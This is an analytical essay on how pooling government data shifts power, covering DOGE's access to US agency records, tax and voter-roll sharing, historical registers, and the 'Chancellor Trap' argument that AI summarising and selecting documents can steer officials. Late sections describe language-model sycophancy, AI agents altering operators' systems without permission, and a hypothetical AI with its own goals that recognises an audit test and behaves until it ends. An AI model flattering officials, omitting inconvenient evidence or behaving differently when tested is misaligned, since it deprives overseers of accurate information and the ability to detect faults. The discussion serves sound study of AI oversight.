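Suppose an immigration officer wants a worker's home address, which the worker gave to the tax office. If the two agencies keep separate records, the officer has to ask the tax office, where someone must decide whether the law allows the disclosure. The exchange also leaves a record that an auditor or judge may later read. If the agencies share one database, the officer can look up the address without another agency's agreement, and the only trace may be an access log that the officer's own employer controls.

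American law puts procedural limits on how federal agencies share personal data. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids agencies to disclose a person's record without written consent unless an exception applies, and requires them to log most disclosures outside the agency. A 1988 amendment requires a written agreement before agencies match databases to check benefit claims. It also requires an agency to verify a match before cutting off anyone's benefits.

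An agency's consent to sharing its data is a weaker safeguard when one person can replace the heads of all the agencies. In early 2025 the US Treasury's most senior career official, the acting head of the Social Security Administration and the acting head of the Internal Revenue Service all left amid disputes over access to their agencies' data. The access went ahead in each case, though the departures alerted the public.

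### The case for pooling

Keeping records separate also does harm. Britain's pension underpayments happened partly because caseworkers had to copy facts between systems. Fraud is harder to find too, because an agency that sees only its own files may not notice that a claimant has died or is already collecting from another programme. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year.

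For three years from December 2023, Congress let the Treasury check payments against Social Security's full list of deaths. In the first five months, the checks prevented or recovered more than $31 million in payments, and the Treasury expected a net gain of about $215 million over the three years. That gain is worthwhile, although it is only about 0.03% of the lower fraud estimate. The checks also required only one list. Much of the benefit of pooling may come from sharing specific facts such as deaths, which agencies can do through a federated exchange while keeping their own records.

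Faster services are the other attraction. In their Schneier on Security essay *AI in Government*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggest that AI could do a preliminary review of disability benefit claims, since about 30,000 Americans die each year waiting for a decision. But they think that the administration's own use of AI had more to do with consolidating power, and that few savings had appeared by September 2025.

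### The order on information silos

*Executive Order 14243*, which Trump signed on 20 March 2025, told agency heads to give officials chosen by the president or the agencies "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and systems. The stated purpose was to find waste, fraud and abuse. Agencies had 30 days to withdraw internal guidance that hindered this access. The order also sought "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, even if a contractor holds the data.

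Nextgov's *Ending data silos* (2025), an opinion piece, welcomed the order and called silos an obstacle to accountability. The watchdog group POGO replied that agencies' safeguards exist to prevent misuse and that the order served the government's deportation goals. The order's text gives the critics some support because its definition of an agency leaves out the Executive Office of the President, so the order did not require the president's own staff to open their records.

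Most of the order applies only "to the maximum extent consistent with law", so it could not override the Privacy Act. A later president could also revoke it. *H.R. 6749*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2025, would make revocation harder by writing the order into law.

### Payments, pensions and personnel files

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had begun seeking access two months before the order. Trump created the team on his first day back in office, and Elon Musk informally led it. At the Treasury, it sought access to the systems that make nearly nine in ten federal payments. The administration said that DOGE was looking for improper payments and modernising old software. Treasury staff mistakenly gave one team member the ability to change a payment database as well as read it, for a brief period. Someone with that ability might be able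 to stop payments to a particular person or organisation.

Nineteen states sued, and in February 2025 a federal judge in New York barred the DOGE team from the Treasury's payment systems, largely because the Treasury had arranged the team's access hastily. By late May she had relaxed the order for members who completed the required training. In August an appeals court threw out another order, from a separate case, that had kept DOGE from personal data at the Treasury and two other agencies. Trained team members could then use the payment systems.

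DOGE also sought Social Security Administration records, which cover nearly everyone with a Social Security number, again citing fraud. In March 2025 Ellen Hollander, a federal judge in Maryland, blocked most of this access and called the search a "fishing expedition". The Supreme Court let it resume in June while the case continued. In January 2026 the government admitted that team members had shared data through an unapproved outside server. One had also signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states, though the government said it had seen no evidence that the group received any data. Hollander then allowed the plaintiffs to investigate whether DOGE had defied her orders, and she has refused to reverse that decision, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

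The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) team did not always understand the Social Security data it was reading. In February 2025, Elon Musk published figures showing millions of people over 100 with no recorded death and suggested that this might be an enormous fraud. The Social Security Administration's inspector general had examined 18.9 million such records in 2023 and found that about 98% of these people were receiving no payments. Staff who had worked with the database for years could have explained this.

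The government did worst in a case about the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' records. In October 2026 a federal court in New York ruled that the office had broken the law by disclosing millions of records to DOGE (Trujillo, *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, 2026). The court will decide on a remedy later. The plaintiffs want DOGE's remaining copies deleted (Federal News Network, *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules*, 2026). The ruling came about 20 months after DOGE first gained access to the records, so it had plenty of time to use them.

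### Tax addresses and deportation

In April 2025 the US Treasury agreed to give immigration authorities the addresses of people they wanted to deport. Federal law keeps tax returns confidential but lets the IRS share some information for criminal investigations. The government said it was using this exception to pursue people who had ignored orders to leave the country, which can be a crime.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the deportation agency, asked the tax service for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the tax service supplied about 47,000. The law requires the requesting agency to provide each person's name and address, which makes it harder to use tax records to find people whose whereabouts the agency doesn't know. In November Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, a federal judge in Washington, suspended the sharing. In February 2026 she found that the tax service had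 broken the law about 42,695 times by disclosing addresses without checking that the requests included a proper one. Those disclosures made up roughly nine in ten of the addresses it supplied. Another judge, in Massachusetts, barred the deportation agency from using the data.

The same month, however, an appeals court refused to block the agreement itself in another case. The decisions are compatible because an agreement's terms can be lawful even if officials break the law in carrying them out. The separation between the agencies failed to prevent the disclosure, but it meant the tax service had to compare each request with its own files, which allowed a judge to count the violations.

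Using tax data in this way may also cost the government money, because workers who expect the tax office to pass on their addresses have a good reason not to file returns. In April 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, estimated that federal revenue could fall by about $313 billion over ten years if immigrants moved into undeclared work. The estimate depends on assumptions about how frightened people would be, so the real figure could be far lower.

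### Voter rolls

Individual states run American elections and keep the voter lists. According to *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ’s nationwide voter roll crusade* (Rivas, 2026), the Justice Department demanded complete lists from 49 states and Washington, D.C., including birth dates, driver's licence numbers and Social Security numbers. The department said it was enforcing election law and looking for non-citizens. At least 18 states complied. The department passed their lists to the Department of Homeland Security to check citizenship, and states in the programme agreed to remove ineligible voters within 45 days of being told about them.

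The Justice Department sued 30 other states and Washington, D.C. By mid-October 2026, judges had issued final rulings in 26 of these cases and dismissed the vast majority, according to ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump's DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026). Trump had appointed eight of the 26 judges. The department first relied on laws that require states to keep accurate voter lists, but judges found that these laws do not entitle the federal government to a copy. It then turned to a 1960 civil rights law meant to expose discrimination against Black voters. Judges held that this law covers voters' registration documents but not the lists that states compile from them.

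On 9 October Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the whole policy, including the use of lists that states had handed over willingly. The government appealed, and in a 2 November opinion she refused to suspend her ruling during the appeal (*Common Cause v. U.S. Department of Justice*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026).

A related dispute concerns SAVE, the DHS system that checks citizenship. Congress created it in 1986 to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. Agencies used to look up one person at a time by immigration number, and the system usually could not confirm the citizenship of people born in the United States, according to the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). In 2025 the administration connected it to Social Security records and allowed bulk searches. A state now uploads names, birth dates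 and full or partial Social Security numbers. DHS sends them to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether they match and whether each person is a citizen or has died. If the state supplied only part of a number, DHS receives the full one for its own records, so a state that checks its voters also adds to the data DHS holds on them.

Judge Sooknanan ruled the expanded voter screening system illegal in June 2026, but on 25 September the Supreme Court let states use it while the case continues. According to *Trump administration can use revamped voter screening tool for now, SCOTUS rules* (Lotz, 2026), the majority said that the federal government must answer states' requests to verify citizenship, and that Sooknanan's ruling stopped it from using the programme it thought best for this. Three justices dissented because they thought disenfranchising even a few lawful voters would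 do more harm than blocking the programme.

The system had scanned at least 67 million registrations by then, according to PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026). Travis County, Texas, investigated 97 people the system had flagged and found that at least 10%, and probably up to 21%, were citizens. One cause of such errors is that Social Security may not have updated the records of people who became citizens after getting their number.

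A very accurate search can still flag mostly the wrong people if it covers a large enough population. Suppose a state has 5 million registered voters and 500 of them are not citizens. If the search finds all 500 but also wrongly flags one citizen in 5,000, about 1,000 citizens will be on its list, making up two-thirds of the total. Travis County's results were better than this, but they still show why somebody has to investigate flagged voters before removing them.

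Federal law stops most states from removing voters in bulk within 90 days of a federal election, which gives people time to correct mistakes. Michigan Public's *A federal law bans late voter roll purges* (2026) describes a Republican effort to get courts to reinterpret this limit. The Supreme Court had not decided the case by 4 December, according to News From The States' *US Supreme Court to weigh last-minute purges of suspected noncitizen voters* (2026).

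In late 2026, a state could check its own voters against combined federal records, but the Justice Department could not use the states' voter lists for its nationwide programme. State officials resisted more successfully than the heads of federal agencies because the president could not dismiss them and most judges agreed that he had no right to the lists. Who appoints the official in charge of a database may therefore matter more than whether the database is kept separate.

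### What pooled records have done elsewhere

The Netherlands had one of Europe's most complete population registers when Germany invaded in 1940. Every resident had a card that recorded their religion. Jacob Lentz, the Dutch official in charge of the registers, designed an identity card for the occupiers that was very hard to forge. The Germans and their Dutch collaborators used the records to find Jews and deport them. About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands were murdered, compared with about 40% in Belgium and a quarter in France.

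The register was only one reason for this difference. The Netherlands also had cooperative police, few escape routes and a civilian occupation government in which the SS had great influence. In *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (2006), the sociologist Marnix Croes found that survival varied widely between Dutch municipalities, although they all used the same registration system. Survival seems to have depended a great deal on how hard the local German security police hunted people in hiding.

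The Dutch resistance thought the records mattered enough to try to destroy them. In March 1943 it set fire to Amsterdam's registry, but most of the cards survived. A central office in The Hague also kept duplicates of identity-card records, which the Germans could use to detect forgeries. British aircraft bombed that office in April 1944 at the resistance's request. The duplicates in The Hague helped an occupier catch people, although South Korea's officials badly needed such copies after the Daejeon fire.

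In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts with reports of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020. They found that local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest. To test whether the technology reduced protest, they used the fact that people protest more in good weather. The same weather produced a smaller increase in protest where police had already bought more of the technology. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of cities, because officials don't control the weather. However, cities that bought more of the technology may also have become stricter in other ways. The study also measured purchases of facial recognition rather than pooling of data, though police need a database that links faces to names to identify a stranger in a crowd.

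Governments can use separate systems for repression too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems, including a policing platform in China and a network of number-plate cameras in the United States. It found that centralised systems under security agencies often escaped formal oversight, while in fragmented ones no single body was clearly responsible for misuse. Six chosen cases can't show which arrangement is more dangerous, but they do show that dividing a system gives little protection if its parts share data freely without supervision.

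### Rulers who act on false figures

Control of information can also leave a ruler knowing less. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Luis Martínez (2022) compared the economic growth that 184 countries reported with the growth in their night-time lights, measured by satellite. Lights tend to increase as an economy grows, and governments can't easily fake them. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more economic growth than democracies did. Martínez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by as much as 35%, so true growth of 2% could be reported as 2.7%.

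Differences in industry and several other characteristics, which could make autocracies' economies produce less light for each dollar, did not explain the gap. The gap was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate. For example, in poor countries it appeared only after they had become too rich to qualify for a type of cheap development loan, and so no longer gained by looking poor.

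A government can publish a false figure that its ruler doesn't believe. Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, told the American ambassador in 2007 that GDP figures for his province were "man-made" and that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. Those measures helped him only as long as local officials didn't know he was watching them. Once a ruler rewards officials for higher electricity use, they have a reason to inflate that figure too.

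Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI may make such mistakes worse, because software learns from records that earlier decisions have distorted. This is nearly the opposite of Harari's claim that AI will favour central control. For example, police might happen to record 60 offences in one district and 40 in another, although the two have equal crime. If software sends 60% of patrols to the first district and police find offences in proportion to their patrols, next year's records will again be 60 and 40 and will seem to confirm the software's forecast. If it sends 80% of patrols there, the records will become 80 and 20, although crime is still equal.

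Democracies make the same mistake, but newspapers, courts and opposition parties may point it out. In an autocracy, the software learns from data supplied by people who censor themselves, so a ruler may mistake fear for contentment. Farrell, Newman and Wallace's argument is persuasive about opinions and policy, though they give examples and don't measure how often this happens. It applies less to facial recognition, because the police soon find out whether they have arrested the right person.

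Elected leaders can also punish the people who bring them bad news. On 1 August 2025 Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau cut its estimates of job growth for May and June by a total of 258,000. He called the figures "rigged" but gave no evidence. The bureau routinely revises its estimates because some employers send their data late.

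The bureau seems to have kept publishing unwelcome figures after the dismissal. In September 2025 it announced that the economy had probably added 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March than it had first estimated. This is weak evidence of independence, because most of that year fell under Trump's predecessor. Its report of a loss of 6,000 jobs in November 2026 is better evidence. A lasting danger is that investors and officials will stop believing favorable figures, because they know someone was dismissed after publishing weak ones.

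### Russia's restriction of Telegram

Russia's government damaged its own army's communications when it slowed Telegram in February 2026. The government accused Telegram of spreading banned material and failing to prevent fraud, but Kolomychenko thinks it acted because it did not control the app and wanted people to move to MAX, a Russian app that it promotes.

Russian units used Telegram groups to send coordinates, share drone video and warn air-defence crews. They relied on Telegram partly because the army's own digital command system still did not fully work after decades of development. Supporters of the war complained openly, which is now rare in Russia. The authorities postponed slowing Telegram in the war zone to give soldiers time to switch. Kolomychenko expected inconvenience and slower coordination but not a collapse, because the army still had radios and cables.

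The restriction could also deprive the Kremlin of information. News and video from the front often appeared on Telegram before official reports mentioned them. A general will find it easier to hide a defeat if soldiers can post only on an app that the state can monitor. The government would gain more control over what the public sees but might itself learn about the defeat later.

### When control gives a ruler more power

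Pooled data seems to strengthen a ruler most when he wants to find particular people and already has the records. Dutch residents had stated their religion before they had reason to fear the question, and immigrants had given the tax office their addresses expecting it to keep them confidential. Neither group could take the information back. Mistakes also do the ruler little harm, because when a search wrongly flags a citizen as a foreigner, the citizen has to find her birth certificate.

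A ruler running an economy or a war needs people to keep reporting things he may not want to hear, and he suffers if their reports are wrong. In these cases, tighter control is likely to make his information worse. The same database can increase a government's power at first and become less reliable later. Tax records, for example, may help the government deport people this year, but they will be less useful in five years if immigrants stop filing returns.

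Cameras are an exception, since people can't easily withhold their faces. But a government that prevents protests can't learn from them. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen argued in *Regularizing Rioting* (2013) that China's leaders tolerated small local protests partly because the protests revealed which officials were corrupt or incompetent.

The American disputes do not yet amount to power concentration, which requires a lasting shift that others can no longer check. States have kept most of the voter lists they refused to hand over, and judges appointed by both parties have ruled against the government. But within the federal government, the president got access to a lot of data by replacing or overruling the people who objected, and courts often took months or years to decide whether that access was legal. A court can order an agency to delete its copies, but it cannot easily confirm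 that none remain.

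## Whether an AI system can come to decide what a government sees

A president who wins access to every federal record still cannot read them all, so people or software must select the few that reach him. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that AI systems doing this work could take over much of the practical business of governing while every official kept their title and authority to sign. This would not require anyone to plot, as an AI-enabled coup would, or citizens to lose their jobs, as gradual disempowerment would.

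### How preparing a decision gives power over it

Niu distinguishes *auctoritas*, the formal right to decide, from *potestas*, the practical capacity to process the information behind the decision. Different parties can hold them. A benefits official who signs off on claims has the right to decide, but if software finds, orders and summarises the records and drafts the decision, the software, or whoever sets it up, has much of the practical capacity.

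This happens because checking takes so long. Suppose an official has 60 cases a day, and approving an AI draft takes two minutes while reading the whole file takes 40. In an eight-hour day she can read about nine files and must approve the other 51 drafts without checking the files. This may be sensible, since the drafts are usually right, and she would probably treat a good human assistant's drafts the same way.

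Ministers have always depended on people who prepare their papers, as Weber observed. AI adds a danger, because if the same model prepares papers for fifty officials, it may leave out the same thing from all of them. Fifty human assistants would tend to leave out different things, and some of them would disagree with each other.

### Three Chinese precedents

In 207 BC Zhao Gao, the chancellor of the Qin empire, brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials what they saw. Some kept quiet, some agreed that it was a horse, and others said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. After that no official dared to contradict him, and the emperor, who could still give orders, no longer received honest reports.

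Niu's AI counterpart is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers often train a model by asking people which of two answers they prefer, building a second model to predict those preferences, and adjusting the first until it scores well. If people prefer to hear that they are right, the model learns to tell them so. A minister who asks an AI system why his plan will work may then get plenty of reasons in favour and few against. The comparison with Zhao Gao is fairly loose, because he set out to frighten people, whereas the people who rate a model's answers mostly don't realise they are teaching it to flatter. Developers can also measure sycophancy and train against it.

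The Tang dynasty provides an example of control over how information is routed to a ruler. After the An Lushan Rebellion of 755–763, emperors wanted military orders to travel faster than the civil service could carry them, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. This let them influence his decisions without forging anything, since news of a famine could not affect his decision to approve a campaign if it arrived afterward.

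Many AI systems that answer questions from a collection of documents first select which documents to give the language model. The software turns the question and each document into lists of numbers that roughly represent their meaning, measures how close each document is to the question, and passes only the closest few to the model. The model writes its answer without access to the rest, and the user usually cannot see what the software left out.

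The Ming dynasty provides an example of control over drafts. In 1380 the Hongwu emperor abolished the post of chancellor to keep all power for himself, which left him with the chancellor's paperwork. In eight days in 1384 he received more than a thousand documents. Later emperors relied on a Grand Secretariat, whose members attached a proposed reply to each document. The emperor usually approved the reply in red ink, though he could write his own.

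Niu's parallel example for AI is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York lawyer filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He signed it because it read like competent legal work, but the other side's lawyers could not find the decisions. Such mistakes are easier to catch in court, because each side pays someone to look for them in the other's documents. A minister approving a draft letter often has nobody in that role.

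### A summary that omits one report

Omissions by an AI system can be hard to notice. In a hypothetical case, a transport minister has to decide whether heavy lorries may use an old bridge, and she asks an AI system whether it is strong enough for 44-tonne lorries. From the department's 40 documents about the bridge, the system selects the eight closest to her question, all inspection reports about strength and lorries. An engineer's note about "unusual strain readings at pier four" ranks fourteenth because it mentions neither, so the system leaves it out. Every sentence in the system's summary is accurate and cites a real report. The minister reads that inspectors found the bridge sound, and the draft order opens it to lorries.

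The minister has no reason to suspect anything. An adviser who checks every citation will find eight genuine documents that support the summary. If the adviser opens five of the 40 documents at random, she has a 12.5% chance of finding the engineer's note. To be certain of finding it, she would have to read all 40, which would remove most of the reason for using the AI system. The engineer might notice when the minister announced the decision, but that would help only if he still worked there and someone listened to him.

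Niu proposes that such systems keep a list of the documents they rejected, with a reason for each. An auditor could then see that the software had dropped a note from an engineer. The department could also test the system in advance by slipping a fake warning into a set of old files and checking whether it appeared in the summary. The Qing emperors, who ruled after the Ming, solved the problem without technology by letting selected officials write to them in secret, bypassing the Grand Secretariat.

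A list of rejected documents would not help if the engineer had saved his note in a database the system did not search.

### Whether digital states hide their AI failures

Niu also tested the argument with data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu measured digital government with a United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1. A country counted as having a failure in a given year if the AI Incident Database, which collects cases from press reports and other public sources, recorded any incident there. Comparing each country with itself over time, Niu found that a 0.1 rise in the index was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident the next year.

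This is weak evidence even for the pattern itself. The estimate is based on only 80 observations and is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A second method gives an estimate that is significant at that level, but it uses only six of the ten countries because the other four had an incident either every year or never. The UN also publishes its index only every two years, so the 80 observations contain less information than 80 separate measurements would.

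The main problem is that someone who sees only press reports cannot tell a safer government from a more secretive one, and a larger sample would not solve it. Suppose a country's AI systems fail seriously ten times a year, and each failure has a 10% chance of reaching the press. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the government improves its systems and halves the number of failures, that chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the government instead gets better at keeping failures quiet, so that there are still ten but each has a 5% chance of reaching the press, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

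Niu accepts that the data cannot rule out that digital states really are safer, but thinks it matters that the number of incidents per head did not clearly fall. This does little to separate the two explanations. In the example, the expected number of reports halves under both, so an unchanged number would count against both. The estimate is also too imprecise to show that nothing changed. To separate the explanations, researchers would need a count of failures that did not depend on publicity, such as one based on audits of randomly chosen decisions.

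Niu's individual cases are more convincing. The Dutch tax authority used risk-scoring software that helped to wrongly label thousands of parents as benefit fraudsters, and Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients false debts for years. Both countries rank high for digital government, and in both the harm went on for a long time before ministers stopped it. But these cases were chosen because they eventually came to light, so we can't tell from them how often failures stay hidden.

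Robodebt also fits the argument about AI less well than it seems. The scheme mostly used simple arithmetic, spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year. Officials, rather than software, kept a legal warning from ministers. They had been advised before the scheme began that it would need new legislation, and a royal commission found that the proposal they sent to the Cabinet left this out.

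### How far governments use AI

The United Arab Emirates has probably gone furthest in giving AI a formal place in government. In 2025 it announced that a "National AI System" would be an advisory member of its Cabinet and of federal bodies' boards from January 2026. It also set up an office to draft and update laws with AI, which it expected to speed up lawmaking by up to 70%. Ministers still make the decisions. The 70% is a forecast, and it is unclear how much of the time saved would otherwise have gone into checking.

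The British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants for three months in late 2024. They used it for tasks such as drafting documents and summarising meetings and emails, and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. People are poor judges of how much time they save, and the Department for Business and Trade's own evaluation found no good evidence that such savings had made its staff more productive.

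Another British tool, Consult, comes closer to deciding what ministers see, because it sorts the public's replies to government consultations into themes. In its first live test, on more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, it found nearly the same themes as officials who read the replies themselves. Comparing the tool with human readers is the right kind of check, but themes are things that many people mention, so a comparison of themes could miss a warning that only one person gives, such as an engineer's report of a worrying strain reading.

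The US Government Accountability Office found that reported uses of AI at 11 federal agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, the kind that writes summaries and drafts, rose from 32 to 282. One "use" can be a small experiment or a system covering a whole agency, so the totals are better evidence of growth than of how much agencies depend on AI. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened a generative AI service to about three million military personnel, civilian staff and contractors.

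These figures show that AI now summarises and drafts for a great many officials, but access is a poor measure of control. A better measure would be how often officials approve an AI draft without changing it or opening the file.

### Whether people follow the advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine even when they have evidence that it is wrong. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable, but not perfect. These students missed events that the aid did not flag, and sometimes followed its advice when other instruments contradicted it. Students without the aid did better at monitoring.

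Evidence on officials is less worrying. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed advice from an algorithm no more than the same advice from a human expert. However, the civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which gave them unusually good reason to be wary of algorithms. If officials trust software as much as they trust an expert, its mistakes can still do a lot of damage.

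In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues asked about 300 Americans to discuss political questions with a chatbot. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between public services. Some unknowingly used a model with a liberal or conservative slant, and their choices moved towards that slant even when it went against their own party. Real mayors have staff, voters and more experience, so they might well be swayed less.

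In all these experiments, people could see the advice. None tested the situation of the transport minister, who never learns that the engineer's note exists.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The largest recent test of hidden influence involved members of the public. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants were given a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used the normal chatbot for all eight weeks, then had one conversation in which it argued with them openly.

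The gap between 1 percentage point for covert argument and 21 for an open conversation comes from treating one survey question as a vote. The true covert effect could easily have been zero. On a finer scale combining three questions, the covert effect was detectable but only about a tenth as large as the open one.

One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. Those who did see the covert arguments still changed their views only about a fifth as much as people in the open conversation, probably because a passing remark persuades much less than a sustained discussion. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

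This is reassuring about secret campaigns aimed at voters, but less so about ministries. An official who uses AI to prepare papers on basic income will raise the subject every day, so opportunities to influence her are common. She may also rely on the system for facts she cannot get elsewhere, whereas the voters could read the news.

Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. An omission leaves no such evidence in the text, so an auditor would find nothing wrong with the summary of the bridge reports, however many times they read it.

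### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission said that an American strike had killed 157 people, 123 of them children, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, Egypt Independent reported.

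Nearly every account begins with an outdated American record that still listed the school building as military. The school had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but between 2013 and 2016 a wall was built to separate them, according to satellite analysis by Amnesty International cited by Air Force Times. The school also had its own website. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the database.

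People close to the investigation disagree about what AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Former military officials and others told Semafor much the same. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports their view that human analysts missed changes in the satellite pictures and that software might have caught those changes. The site had probably been on a target list that the military compiled over decades.

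In September, people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review gave Bloomberg an account with a different emphasis, listing too much reliance on AI among several preventable failures (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). According to EconoTimes' summary, the Maven targeting system took in the old record and recommended the site, and some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

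Each of the parties has its own account:

- President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain, and later said he would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*.
- The American military had not officially accepted responsibility by September, but Central Command had tightened its checks and was using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026).
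- Palantir, which built Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September.
- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Claude scanned and summarised documents within Maven.
- Iran's state broadcaster blames outdated intelligence and poor human oversight of AI, in PressTV's *How US-Israeli war machine used AI and flawed intelligence* (2026).

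The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

The two leaked accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. The error was in the database years before Maven read it, so AI did not create it. But Maven may have made the error harder to catch by cutting the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Another half-hour of human checking for each of the roughly 1,000 targets struck on the first day would have taken 500 hours, or about 21 teams working around the clock for a day. The Pentagon could surely have staffed those teams, so the lack of checking was at least partly a choice. But slower checking might not have saved the school, since earlier reviewers had also missed the change.

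Retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision. Few people dispute this, but Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, reject the assumption that a decision is accountable just because a person is formally in charge. An officer who approves a target from a false record, with no sign that anyone has questioned it, is in much the same position as the transport minister.

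Minab supports part of Niu's argument, because officials kept the right to decide but lacked a document they needed. The note was missing because two databases weren't connected, so the case doesn't show AI choosing to withhold anything. Separate databases can protect people from their own government, but here they prevented the officers choosing targets from learning about a school.

### Accident, steering and an AI's own goals

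An AI system could influence a government by accident, at its maker's direction, or in pursuit of its own goals. So far, there is good evidence only for accidental influence. Models flatter their users, search software misses relevant documents, and people follow bad advice from machines. If the Bloomberg account is right, Minab is another example.

The maker of an AI system can clearly steer what it says. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions, which suggests that one employee may be able to alter its answers without the company's approval. Users noticed almost at once because the claims were so crudely inserted. The experiments with slanted chatbots show that subtler steering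 can change people's opinions, at least when they discuss the subject at length. But these examples involve members of the public, and there is no well-documented case of a company secretly steering a government through the AI that prepares its papers. The opportunity to do so is growing. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the American government has told a court it used Musk's AI in strikes on Iran.

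The evidence for an AI system pursuing its own goals inside a government is much thinner. AI agents have altered their operators' systems without permission, which shows that they can act against their operators' wishes. Such a system would also need a lasting aim that depended on what officials believed, and it would have to filter their information consistently enough to serve that aim without anyone noticing. Nobody has shown an AI system doing this to a government.

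The transport minister could not tell these causes apart by reading her summary. Her department would have to run the same search many times with different documents. If the system missed warnings of every kind, the likely cause would be a poor search method, which engineers could fix. If it missed mainly the warnings that were bad for its maker's business, the department would need a different supplier. A system with its own goals would be the hardest to catch, because it might recognise the test and include every warning until the test was over.

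## Whether control of data can be divided without weakening the state

Governments can guard against AI systems, companies, foreign states and their own leaders by dividing control of data, which makes it harder for any one party to read, change or cut off the data alone. For example, a department that suspects that its AI system is leaving out warnings can ask someone to read the original files, provided that person can reach them without the system. These precautions all require money or time, and some reduce one danger while making another worse.

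### One query through X-Road

Estonian agencies have exchanged data through X-Road since 2001. In this federated system, each agency keeps its own records and answers other agencies' queries instead of sending everything to a central database.

Suppose an official at the Social Insurance Board needs a claimant's address, which the population register holds. She logs in to the board's own system with her identity card, and the system checks whether her job entitles her to see the address. The board's gateway, a computer that handles its outside traffic, signs the request with the board's digital key, encrypts it and sends it directly to the register's gateway. That gateway checks the signature against a list of what each agency may request. If the board may request addresses, the register returns only the address. A central server gives the gateways the list of members, but the query doesn't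 pass through it.

Both gateways keep a signed, time-stamped log, so an official who wanted to hide a lookup would have to tamper with records at two agencies. The claimant can also see on a government website which agencies have looked her up, although the website does not cover every database and omits some police enquiries.

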